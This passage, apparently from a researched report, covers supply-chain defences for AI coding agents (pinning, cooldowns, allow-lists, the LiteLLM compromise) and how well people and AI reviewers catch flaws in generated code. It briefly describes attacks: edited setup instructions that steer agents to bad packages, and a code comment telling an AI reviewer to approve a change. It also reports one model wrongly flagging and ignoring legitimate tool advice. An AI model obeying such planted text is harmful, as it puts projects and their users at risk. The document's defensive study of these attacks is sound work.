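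Library maintainers can make generated code safer by choosing secure defaults, because models tend to use a library in whatever way is easiest. If an agent replaces such a library with its own code, the project loses those defaults, and the agent must write any security checks they provided.

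## Can pinning and allow-lists keep bad packages out?

A team that keeps a maintained library for its fixes and safe defaults also has to avoid any malicious releases of that library. The team can control when new versions arrive and limit which packages an agent may install.

### From a version number to a lockfile

Suppose a Python project lists LiteLLM as a dependency without specifying a version. Each new installation then fetches the newest release. The team can take three steps to restrict what gets installed.

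1. It asks for an exact version, such as 1.82.6. The installer now ignores later releases of LiteLLM, but it still chooses versions of the packages that LiteLLM needs.
2. It adds a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the package file. Changing even one byte of the file produces a different hash, so the installer can reject an altered file that has the right name and version.
3. It uses a tool to record the version and hash of every package in the tree in a lockfile, and installs only from that file.

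| Measure | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions of direct dependencies | Later releases of those packages | New releases of transitive dependencies |
| Hashes | A changed file under an old version number | Anything harmful in the file when someone recorded the hash |
| Lockfile with hashes | Unplanned changes anywhere in the tree | Bad versions in the tree when someone created or updated the lockfile |

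PyPI's LiteLLM incident report warns that the output of pip freeze, a common way to list a project's packages, is not a secure lockfile because it has no hashes. It also recommends hashes for build system components, because anyone with enough access can move a version label, as the attackers who compromised Trivy did.

A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but it can't prove that the file was safe at the time. A developer who created a lockfile around noon UTC on 24 March could have recorded LiteLLM 1.82.8 with a correct hash.

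Accidental flaws get through in the same way. After the March attack, LiteLLM published a list of "verified safe versions" up to 1.82.6, with their hashes. It had checked that each release matched the source code and contained no traces of the malware. LiteLLM later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks API keys, so several of the verified versions were vulnerable. A team that pinned 1.82.6, as the company had advised, avoided the malware but needed 1.83.7 to fix the flaw.

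### Who received the malicious LiteLLM

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI quarantined them itself, so its timing is more reliable than LiteLLM's 40-minute estimate.

At LiteLLM's usual rate of 15 to 20 million installations a week, PyPI would expect roughly 230,000 to 300,000 installations in that time. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version. The estimate assumes a steady rate of installation. It also measures downloads rather than victims, since one automated build system can download a package many times.

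According to LiteLLM's notice, people who installed the package without specifying a version during the attack could have received the malware, while those who stayed on 1.82.6 or earlier did not. The maintainers said their official Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle of the program and its dependencies, was also unaffected because it pinned those dependencies and didn't use the compromised PyPI packages. Avoiding those packages would have protected the image even without pinning, so the users who stayed on an older version are better evidence that pinning helps.

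In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline published the malicious version 1.107.0 to both PyPI and the Docker registry, so using the official Docker image gave no protection. Earlier versions were still safe, and pinning one would have protected users of either the package or the image.

A pinned version must also be available whenever a system installs it. When PyPI quarantined LiteLLM in March, it blocked every version. One user on Hacker News complained that this broke systems pinned to good versions, because they installed the package each time they started. Building the program once and storing the result would have avoided this.

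### When pinning makes little difference

Some teams pin only their direct dependencies, the packages they chose themselves. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested this approach on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects. They used an npm option that reconstructs what npm would have installed on a past date. For five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, they worked out each project's dependency tree twice, once with its original version ranges and once with every direct dependency pinned. They counted the links in each tree that would accept a new version automatically, because a malicious release could enter through any of them.

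Pinning reduced the median number of these links from 65 to 60 and the average from 432 to 428. A project can pin only its direct dependencies this way, and the typical GitHub project in the study had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones. The maintainers of each package in the tree decide which versions of its dependencies to accept.

In large trees, pinning made things slightly worse. According to the study's statistical model, pinning multiplies the number of open links by about

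e^(−0.519 + 0.084 ln *n*)

where *n* is the number of packages in the tree. This gives 17% fewer open links for a tree of 50 packages, but 6% more for a tree of 1,000. The effect changes direction at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects had trees at least that large.

The increase comes from how npm handles version conflicts. Suppose a project and one of its packages both use a date library. The project accepts any version from 1.2 up to 2.0, and the package needs at least 1.3. npm can install one copy of version 1.5 for both. If the project pins the library to 1.2.0, npm has to install a second, newer copy for the package. That copy can still receive a malicious update, and it may bring dependencies that the older version didn't have.

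Pinning also raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.1 to 2.7. The simulation assumed that nobody updated the pins for a year, so a team that maintains them should do better. It counted openings for an attack, not real attacks, and treated every package as an equally likely target. Most other package managers install only one version of each package, so He and colleagues expect that pinning would have little benefit there but would not add openings.

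Despite its title, the paper supports some kinds of pinning. It recommends that application developers save a lockfile with their project, as 44% of the GitHub projects did. Library authors can't protect their users this way, because npm ignores a library's lockfile when someone installs the library in another project.

He and colleagues therefore simulated a shared effort in which the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed each update. This reduced the average spread of a malicious release by 30%. The reduction would be 76% if npm let those packages pass their complete lockfiles on to users. Both figures assume that reviewers work instantly and catch every malicious update.

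For an agent, the main risk comes when the lockfile changes. An agent that adds a package usually gets the newest version, and the package manager then records that version for everyone to install. When Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, its default rules allowed the agent to install packages the project already listed, as long as it hadn't edited the list in that session. They didn't allow packages the agent chose itself. Willison (2026) pointed out that these rules would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack in a project that listed its packages without pinning them.

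### Waiting before an update

A *cooldown* makes an installer ignore any version published less than a set time ago, in the hope that someone will find and remove a malicious release before the delay ends.

William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025, after looking at ten prominent supply-chain attacks from 2024 and 2025. In eight of them, attackers had less than a week to do damage. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) quotes his estimate of "an 80-90% reduction in exposure". Ten attacks are too few to support a precise percentage, and the sample can't include undiscovered attacks.

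A larger evaluation supports his argument. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The attacks produced 41 malicious releases. Half were online for about three hours or less, and none with a known removal time stayed up longer than two and a half days.

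| Cooldown | Malicious releases kept out | Delay to a fix with no exemption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 41 | None |
| One day | 36 of 41 | 1 day |
| Seven days | 40 of 41 | 7 days |

The remaining release has no known removal time. In this sample, most of the benefit comes from the first day. But a single attack often produced several releases, so the 41 results aren't independent. The sample also covers only attacks that someone noticed and documented. Attackers could adapt by writing malware that does nothing suspicious for its first two weeks.

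In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects that a cooldown works only if other people install the release first. He accepts that most attacks are discovered within a few days, but he considers the benefit to each user modest. According to Brockmeier, Woodruff replied that users with a cooldown depend mainly on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly.

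The attacks of March 2026 support both views. Socket detected the malicious axios release within minutes, while the LiteLLM malware was discovered because it froze a developer's laptop. PyPI also received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users. If everyone had waited a week before installing new releases, scanners would still have examined LiteLLM, but the developer would not yet have installed it and noticed the problem.

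Paterson would rather have registries hold each new release in a public queue before distributing it. Scanners could check it there, and a maintainer would get a notice about a release they hadn't made. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but thinks instant publishing is now too well established to remove easily.

### What a seven-day delay costs

A project with a seven-day cooldown uses webfetch, the invented package from earlier. Attackers publish a malicious version on Monday at 9:00, and the registry removes it at noon. The project couldn't have installed that version until the following Monday, so the project is safe from this attack.

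A month later, the maintainers release an urgent fix for a flaw in how webfetch checks certificates. The same rule now keeps the project on the vulnerable version for another week, although attackers can already read about the flaw in the advisory. That is a long delay, because exploited flaws are often listed as exploited within days of becoming public.

To avoid delaying security fixes, some tools exempt them from the cooldown. Andrew Nesbitt's survey of the tools, *package managers need to cool down* (2026), reports that Dependabot's security updates skip its cooldown. Dependabot also switches off any cooldown in the JavaScript installers pnpm and Yarn while it prepares a security fix. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the delay if the version a project already uses has a security advisory. With Ruby's Bundler, someone has to notice the fix and set the cooldown to zero for that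 installation.

These automatic exemptions work only if an advisory exists. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, the fix is held back like any other release. Announcing it has risks too, because attackers can use AI to work out from the patch how to exploit the flaw. In response, LiteLLM has announced a private registry that will give organisations fixes for its most severe flaws before the public release. Users of the public version will wait longer for those fixes.

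Checks on where a release came from can also block fixes. An optional pnpm policy refuses any version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version of the same package had. For example, it refuses a release without provenance if an earlier one had it. Santos-Grueiro found that the policy stopped 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages from installing. Fourteen of those were blocked because of a single release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version.

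The policy would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day cooldown missed, so the two rules together would have kept out all 41. However, Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers had enough access to get 15 of the 17 past the policy by adding the missing evidence.

### Where cooldowns apply

Few projects chose a cooldown before it became a default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had adopted its cooldown, and none had dropped it entirely. Seven days was by far the most common delay.

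Among projects that adopted a cooldown purely for security, more than half did so after a warning from a tool that checks configuration files. One such tool, zizmor, recommends at least seven days by default, so the choice of seven days is not evidence that it is the best length. GitHub has since given Dependabot a default cooldown of three days. Tanaka and colleagues stress that they studied adoption and have no evidence about whether cooldowns prevent attacks.

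Dependabot's setting affects only the updates that Dependabot proposes. An agent that runs an install command bypasses it, so the cooldown also has to be set in the package manager, preferably for the whole machine. The main JavaScript and Python installers supported cooldowns by August 2026. Support was still under discussion for Go and PHP's Composer, and Nesbitt found no sign of a plan for Java's Maven or Gradle.

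Some cooldowns can also let new releases through. The one-day default in pnpm 11 allows a version less than a day old if no older one meets the project's requirements, while a cooldown the user sets explicitly does not. For components of GitHub's build system, Dependabot measures age from the date of the code change, so a release published yesterday from code written 100 days ago passes a seven-day cooldown.

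### Agents that choose old versions

Agents often specify package versions that are too old. The version numbers come from the model's training data, which may be many months out of date, and the agent may write one into a project without checking for anything newer.

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a tool that checks an agent's chosen package versions against the latest releases in the registry. The check runs when the agent tries to save a list of dependencies or run an install command with a specific version. The tool blocks the action if the agent has chosen an older version, a range that excludes the latest one, or a package that doesn't exist. For an outdated version, the error message includes the release to use instead, and the agent tries again.

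The researchers tested YUL on 60 tasks in six package systems and ran each task three times with YUL and three times without. The tasks asked for a feature without naming a package. Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs where it used the expected package (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). With YUL, Opus first tried an outdated version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them. DeepSeek ended on the latest release in 52 of 54 such runs.

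GitHub Actions, GitHub's build system, accounts for much of this result. It has no install command that finds the latest version, and without YUL both agents wrote an outdated version label every time. Outside GitHub Actions, YUL corrected 10 of 13 outdated runs for Opus and all 25 for DeepSeek. Neither agent declared an outdated version in the npm or PyPI tasks, mostly because they used install commands that look up the latest release, so YUL had nothing to correct for small JavaScript and Python utilities.

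Two of Opus's three failures involved a part of Rust's dependency file that YUL doesn't read. In the third, the agent had deliberately kept an older version for compatibility. DeepSeek wrongly flagged YUL's message as a possible prompt injection in 11 runs because the message recommended releases newer than the model's training data. It ignored the advice in two. Claude Code instructs its model to treat such messages as coming from the user, and Opus never objected to them.

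The experiment didn't count vulnerabilities, and an outdated version isn't always vulnerable. The latest version can also be unsafe. On 24 March, a tool following YUL's rule would have rejected LiteLLM 1.82.6 and recommended the malicious 1.82.8 until PyPI removed it.

YUL therefore pushes agents towards the new releases that cooldowns block. Suppose version 4.1 of a package came out two months ago, 4.2 ten days ago and 4.3 yesterday. With YUL and a strict seven-day cooldown, the agent can't install any of them, because YUL rejects 4.1 and 4.2 and the package manager rejects 4.3.

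A combined rule could define "latest" as the newest version that has passed the cooldown and has no known vulnerability. Here it would choose 4.2. If 4.2 had an advisory and 4.3 fixed it, the rule would choose 4.3 despite the cooldown. The tool would then write the chosen version and its hash to the lockfile. Sharma and colleagues didn't test such a rule, but YUL already looks up releases and suggests replacements, so it would only need to look up release dates and advisories too.

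### Approving packages in advance

A company can enforce a package allow-list with a *private registry*, its own server for approved packages. It sets the agent's installer to use that server and blocks the public registries with a network rule. Otherwise the agent could download a package from somewhere else.

The protection depends on what the list specifies.

| What the agent may install | Malicious new release of a known package | Malicious package under a new name | Old version with a known flaw |
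|---|---|---|---|
| Any version of an approved package | Gets in | Blocked | Gets in |
| Only approved versions, with hashes | Blocked unless a reviewer approves it | Blocked | Gets in until someone withdraws approval |
| Anything in a full copy of a public registry | Gets in once copied | Gets in once copied | Gets in |

About 700 to 800 new projects appear on PyPI each day. According to PyPI, most malware on the site arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. Even a simple allow-list of package names keeps this malware out. The LiteLLM attack was different because it put malware in a package that many companies would already have approved.

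Copying a public registry does not mean approving its contents. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a study of malware detection, found more than 4,500 malicious packages on the main sites it identifies as downstream copies of PyPI. A private registry that copies packages automatically needs a way to remove a package after the public registry does. But it can also keep supplying a good version during a quarantine.

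Linux distributions take a more careful approach. Before a new version of a package reaches Fedora's users, for example, a maintainer has to update the distribution's own package and send it through review and a build system. A company can do the same for a few dozen packages, but it would struggle to review the hundreds of transitive dependencies in a typical JavaScript project.

Some companies, including Sonatype, sell automated substitutes for cooldowns. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* recommends a "repository firewall", which quarantines suspicious releases and lets them through once it classifies them as safe. If it accurately distinguishes fixes from attacks, urgent fixes don't have to wait a week.

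### Invented packages and misleading instructions

In a 2025 study cited by Sharma and colleagues, Spracklen and others generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that at least 5.2% of the packages the leading models recommended didn't exist. Letting a model look up information first reduced the number of invented packages in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language, according to a 2026 comparison of defences that Sharma and colleagues also cite.

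A check against the registry blocks an invented package name only until someone registers it. In one trial, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, and YUL blocked it. If an attacker had already registered that name, YUL would have accepted the malicious version, because the package would have existed and that version would have been the latest. A cooldown would have held it back for a few days, while an allow-list would have kept it out however long it had been public.

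Invented versions are more common in some tests but usually less dangerous. Sonatype found that 27.76% of AI-generated upgrade recommendations named versions that didn't exist, according to Techzine. An attacker would normally need access to the maintainer's account to publish a missing version, so the installation usually fails. The figure comes from a vendor and doesn't apply to agents that get the current version from the package manager, as both agents usually did in the npm and PyPI tasks.

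Attackers can also steer an agent by changing what it reads. Sharma and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Bagmar and Saraf edited projects' setup instructions. The edited text directed agents to an untrusted registry, a misspelled package name or a version with a known vulnerability. Bagmar and Saraf also built a check on install commands that caught 10 of their 11 attacks.

An allow-list should specify package names, the registry's address, and approved versions. A list of names alone stops a misspelled package, but it may accept a package with the right name from the wrong registry, and it doesn't stop a vulnerable version of an approved package. The list has to be stored where the agent can't edit it, or the instructions that lead the agent to install a bad package could also lead it to add that package to the list.

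### What approval can miss

A reviewer can approve a script that later becomes malicious without anyone changing it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that SafeDep researchers demonstrated this in January 2026 with a Python script that named a required package but not a version. At the time of the review, the package was harmless or didn't exist yet, so even a perfect review would have found no malware. The attacker could later publish a malicious version, which the uv tool would download the next time an agent ran the script.

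Pinning the script's dependencies, and using a lockfile for the transitive ones, closes this route. A team that approves skills should refuse any script with unpinned packages and run approved scripts in a sandbox that can't reach public registries.

Approved code can also leak secrets by accident. In March 2026, shortly before the first attack, LiteLLM reported a bug in how it logged the results of *guardrails*, checks that users can add to a model's requests and replies. If a guardrail returned the full request, the log could include the user's API key in readable form, and anyone with access to the log might see it. A malware scan would not be expected to flag this bug, and a hash check would have confirmed that the leaking version was genuine. To catch the leak, a reviewer would have had to run the program with a dummy key and search the logs for that key.

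The same test would suit a skill that handles passwords or tokens. Reading its instructions and checking its packages against a list won't show whether an error message or debugging line prints a secret into the agent's conversation.

### Does a strict list make agents write more code?

If an allow-list blocks a package an agent tries to install, the agent can look for an approved one, ask the user, or write the function itself. Writing it may be the easiest way to finish the task. A company could then install only approved packages and still accumulate generated code that no allow-list covers.

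The YUL experiment provides some indirect evidence that blocking packages doesn't noticeably push agents towards writing their own code. Opus finished without declaring any dependency in 34 of 180 runs without YUL and 36 of 180 with it. For DeepSeek, the number fell from 40 to 31. But YUL nearly always offered another version of the same package, so the agent had an easy way to comply. A list that blocks a package without offering an alternative might have a very different effect.

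The npm tasks also show that agents may leave out a package even when nothing blocks it. Sharma and colleagues based these tasks on the ten most-downloaded npm packages, many of which do small jobs. In runs without blocking, Opus declared the expected package in only 9 of 30, and DeepSeek in 8. An allow-list for npm would have had nothing to check in most of these runs.

The login task in Amplifying's tests is closer to an outright refusal, because Claude Code couldn't create the account it needed and wrote its own code instead. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but login code is the kind a team would least want an agent to improvise.

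A company can measure an allow-list's effect on its own projects by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the list, then counting how often the agent writes its own code for a job after being refused a package. It can also include an approved alternative in each refusal message, as YUL does. For logins, encryption and archive extraction, the message should include an instruction to stop and ask when no approved package will do.

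## Can review catch the flaws in generated code?

Generated code has no publisher, version or hash for a team to approve, so review is the main defence against its flaws. The table applies the main forms of review to two examples from earlier sections: an archive extractor that doesn't check where it writes files, and an identifier function that picks eight of its 62 characters more often than the others.

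| Form of review | Missing path check | Biased identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading | Visible to a reviewer who knows the check is needed | Visible to a reviewer who knows the problem with remainders |
| Static analysis | Found if a rule matches the code | Found if a rule matches the code |
| Ordinary tests | Missed | Missed if they check only length and characters |
| Fuzzing | Found if the fuzzer watches where files land | Missed, because nothing crashes |
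| Comparison with the original package | Found if someone tries a hostile file name and the original rejects it | Found if someone compares character counts |
| Second model | Often found, but not reliably | Often found, but not reliably |
| Formal proof | Ruled out if the specification forbids it | Ruled out by checking every byte value |

Most of these measures help only with committed code. One-off code usually runs before anyone can review it, so a sandbox has to limit the harm.

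### Human reading

A human reviewer can notice a missing check that no tool has a rule for, or ask why the project needs the function. But this works only if someone reads the code, and people read a smaller share of it as agents write more.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

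The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is reassuring about obvious breakages but is weak evidence about security. A team reverses a change when someone notices a problem, and an extractor that accepts hostile file names works normally until an attacker uses one. A team that does find a vulnerability may fix it with a new change instead of reversing the old one. According to He and colleagues, a growing number of pull requests also dilutes the share of reversals, and the measure misses defects and incidents.

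The study's 28 months may also have been too short to reveal some flaws. Bajaj and colleagues found a flaw in the Linux kernel that had survived for more than four years. A similar flaw could have entered the company's code in the first month without affecting the results.

Human review also varies in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users caused much of it. For people running fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, and it later fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026)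 found that most pull requests written by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review.

Reviewers may also be less critical of agents' code. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared agents' and people's pull requests in one Python project, crewAI. They used a model to measure how closely each new function resembled existing functions, and scored each pull request by its closest match. Agents averaged 0.287 and people 0.153, so agents' changes were more redundant, although the score isn't the percentage of duplicated code.

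In a wider set of 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects, reviewers' comments were more often neutral or joyful and less often angry or disgusted when the work came from agents rather than people. Huang and colleagues think plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful, but they didn't check whether reviewers noticed the duplicates, so their data can't confirm this. Reviewers may also be less inclined to get angry at a program than at a colleague.

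### How much code can a team read?

Supporters of generated code point out that a short function is easier to read than a package. The figures below give an illustrative estimate of that advantage. They assume that a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and that a package brings in 19 transitive dependencies. They also assume that each of these 20 packages has 500 lines and that 5% of the code changes every month.

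| Work | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One generated function | 30 | 9 minutes |
| First audit of the package and its dependencies | 10,000 | 50 hours |
| One month of updates to them | 500 | 2.5 hours |
| 400 generated functions in a month | 12,000 | 60 hours |

Reading one function takes far less time than auditing the package. But if an agent writes 400 functions a month, the team has more code to read each month than in the whole first audit. Over a year, the team would have to read 144,000 lines of generated code, compared with 16,000 for the package and its updates.

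The comparison depends on what the 400 functions do. If each one replaces a different package, auditing all those packages would probably take much longer than reading the functions. But agents tend to duplicate code, so many of the functions likely repeat the same few jobs. In that case, a handful of approved components would save most of the reading, because a reviewer would see a one-line call in place of each new function. Companies can also share the results of a package audit, while nobody outside a team has much reason to read its private code. Hardly anyone audits all their packages, though, so many teams would be comparing 60 hours of reading functions with no auditing at all.

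At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

### Static analysis

A static analyser examines code without running it, usually by looking for known dangerous patterns. It can check every change a team makes, and it works well for finding mistakes such as building a database query directly from a user's text. It is much less useful when the flaw depends on arithmetic or on a rule specific to the project, such as which customers may see which records.

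In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested six common analysers on 90 flaws in AI-written C and Python programs. The tools caught two of the flaws, and only because the same code contained a function widely considered unsafe. CodeQL, one of the best-known analysers, caught none.

The 98% miss rate applies only to these 90 flaws. Blain and Noiseux founded a company that makes a competing analyser, and they used that product to prove the flaws. Many were arithmetic errors in C that cause a program to set aside too little memory, which are rare in small JavaScript and Python utilities.

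If an agent uses a scanner's warnings to revise its code, the team needs some other check to judge the result. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and compared 66 of the techniques on one model. The security techniques reduced scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

### Tests, fuzzing and comparison

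Tests are good at enforcing rules that someone has thought of, but much worse at revealing rules that everyone missed. For example, as long as a test with the file name ../../evil.sh stays in place, it will fail if a later version of the extractor loses its path check.

*Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. It suits code that reads untrusted files or messages, but many security flaws don't cause a crash. To catch the extractor's flaw, someone has to add a check that reports an error when a file is written outside the destination folder. Bajaj and colleagues think agents can help by writing these checks and the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code.

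A flaw in the Linux kernel shows how much fuzzing can miss. Google had been fuzzing the kernel continuously since 2016, and people had reviewed the code several times. The flaw appeared only when one part of the kernel changed a list of network connections just as another part was sending data to them. Many fuzzers concentrate on inputs that reach new code, and they had no signal that this timing mattered. An agent identified the functions involved and directed the fuzzer to them, which eventually triggered the flaw. Small utilities seldom have such timing problems, so fuzzing should work better on them.

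If the code replaces a package, the team can also compare the two, though code that matched the package exactly would have the same flaws. The package's past advisories list old flaws that reviewers can look for, as in the search of the SafeLibs rewrites. For code with no predecessor, reviewers have to rely on a written specification, as in zerodep's contract-linked review.

### A second model as reviewer

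AI reviewers have improved quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot frequently missed serious flaws such as SQL injection and commented mostly on style and typos. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models received each change and the surrounding code, but no hint about the flaw.

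| Reviewer | Vulnerabilities found | Average cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four were not statistically clear. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers, but 96.9% of its verdicts matched those of an older model. The test covered only C, C++ and Rust, so the rates may differ for JavaScript or Python utilities.

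Specialised security tools had mixed effects. Anthropic's security review software raised Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 percentage points at about ten times the cost. OpenAI's equivalent lowered GPT-5.6 sol's score by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

Ordinary bugs may be harder to catch. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 changes to Python projects that had introduced a known defect, usually a logic error. The best reviewer found about a third of the defects, although the models tested were older ones such as GPT-5.2. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team could therefore find a reviewer's comments useful without realising how many defects it misses.

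### Wrong diagnoses and false alarms

An AI reviewer can report a problem in a file that contains a flaw but describe a different fault, as happened in 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues analysed. One nine-line change to curl, a widely used download tool, contained a flaw that let the program keep using memory after freeing it. All eight models commented on the file, but four reported that the program never freed the memory, and the three GPT models reported a logic error.

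When a reviewer rejects flawed code for the wrong reason, a developer may fix the reported problem and assume the code is safe. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that let users look up saved work by its identifier without checking that it belonged to their project. The reviewer rejected the change because of an unrelated problem with displaying secrets. Fixing only that problem would still have let users look up other projects' saved work.

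Chen and colleagues compared their reviewer, PRGuard, with the commercial product CodeRabbit on 12 vulnerabilities in real projects. Both rejected ten of the changes, but PRGuard gave the right reason for all ten and CodeRabbit for only four. The comparison favours PRGuard because it had discovered these vulnerabilities. Still, CodeRabbit's six wrong diagnoses are a good reason not to judge a reviewer by its rejections alone.

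Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, which is harder to do. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) gave open-weight models, which anyone can download, both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a file. Most of the time a model gave both versions the same verdict, so it was wrong about one of them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models also tend to reject code that meets its requirements.

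Running an attack to confirm each report helps, but some false alarms still get through. Agents used by Bajaj and colleagues reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a working demonstration. Many were false alarms. Some attacks worked only in the test environment, and others revealed only data that the users were allowed to see. Results vary widely. In the test mentioned earlier, nearly all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports were correct.

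When most code is safe, even a modest rate of false alarms can make most warnings false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of a month's 400 generated functions are vulnerable. An AI reviewer that finds 75% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 15 vulnerable functions and 38 safe ones. A person can read those 53 functions in about eight hours, compared with 60 hours for all 400. But fewer than three in ten of the warnings are real, and the reviewer misses five vulnerable functions.

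### Do models share blind spots?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection but acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of flaws it tends to write. The paper suggests approving a change only if several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, agree.

Different models share many misses. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, all eight models missed 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would be about 0.05 (the product of the eight miss rates, multiplied by 265). Because of this overlap, adding reviewers helps less than their individual scores suggest. All eight models together found only one more vulnerability than the best four. The overlap doesn't prove that the models have the same weaknesses, since some flaws are harder for any reviewer to find.

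Models can also recognise some of the flaws in their own code. When Blain and Noiseux showed five models their own vulnerable code and asked for a security review, the models recognised the flaw in 70 of 89 cases. In another experiment, agents recognised a similar share of the flaws they had copied. Neither test included safe code, so the models could have scored well by flagging all code as vulnerable.

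It is unclear whether adding a different model to the review helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items written by Claude, which included code, documentation and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer.

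Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* that review by a second model can do harm. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then had a reviewer produce a final version of each solution without running the code.

| Author | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
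| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

In one experiment, GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's faulty programs but broke 13 that had worked. The experiment measured correctness on contest problems, not security, but it suggests choosing a reviewer for its ability as well as for being a different model. It also supports having the reviewer report problems instead of rewriting the code, and rerunning the tests after any repair.

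An AI reviewer also reads text that an attacker may control. The attacker could write in a code comment that another function has already checked the file path, or instruct the reviewer to approve the change. The reviewer has to verify such claims against the code itself.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can show that a program has a property for every possible input, which testing cannot do for most programs. Blain and Noiseux instead used formal proof to show that a harmful input existed.

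Suppose a C program reserves memory for *n* numbers of four bytes each and calculates the total size with 32-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 2^32. A solver can find the input *n* = 2^30 + 1. The program then needs 2^32 + 4 bytes, but the calculation gives 4, so the program reserves space for one number and tries to store more than a billion.

The proof applies only where its assumptions hold. If another part of the program limits *n* to 1,000, an attacker can't use this input. Most modern computers would also do this calculation with 64-bit numbers, which are large enough. A proof about one function doesn't establish that an attacker can reach it, though Blain and Noiseux call such flaws "formally proven exploitable".

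Proving that code is safe takes more work, because someone has to state what "safe" means. This is easy for part of the identifier function. A program can try all 256 values of a byte and confirm that each character comes up equally often. That check proves there is no bias if the bytes are random, but not that they come from a secure source. For an archive extractor, the specification has to cover links as well as file names, because an archive can contain a link that leads outside the folder. If it omits links, an unsafe extractor can still pass. Blain and Noiseux didn't prove any of the generated programs secure, so their study doesn't show how practical such proofs would be for everyday utilities.

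### Guidance before the agent writes

A team can also try to prevent flaws by giving the agent security advice before it writes any code. Unlike human review, this works for one-off code too.

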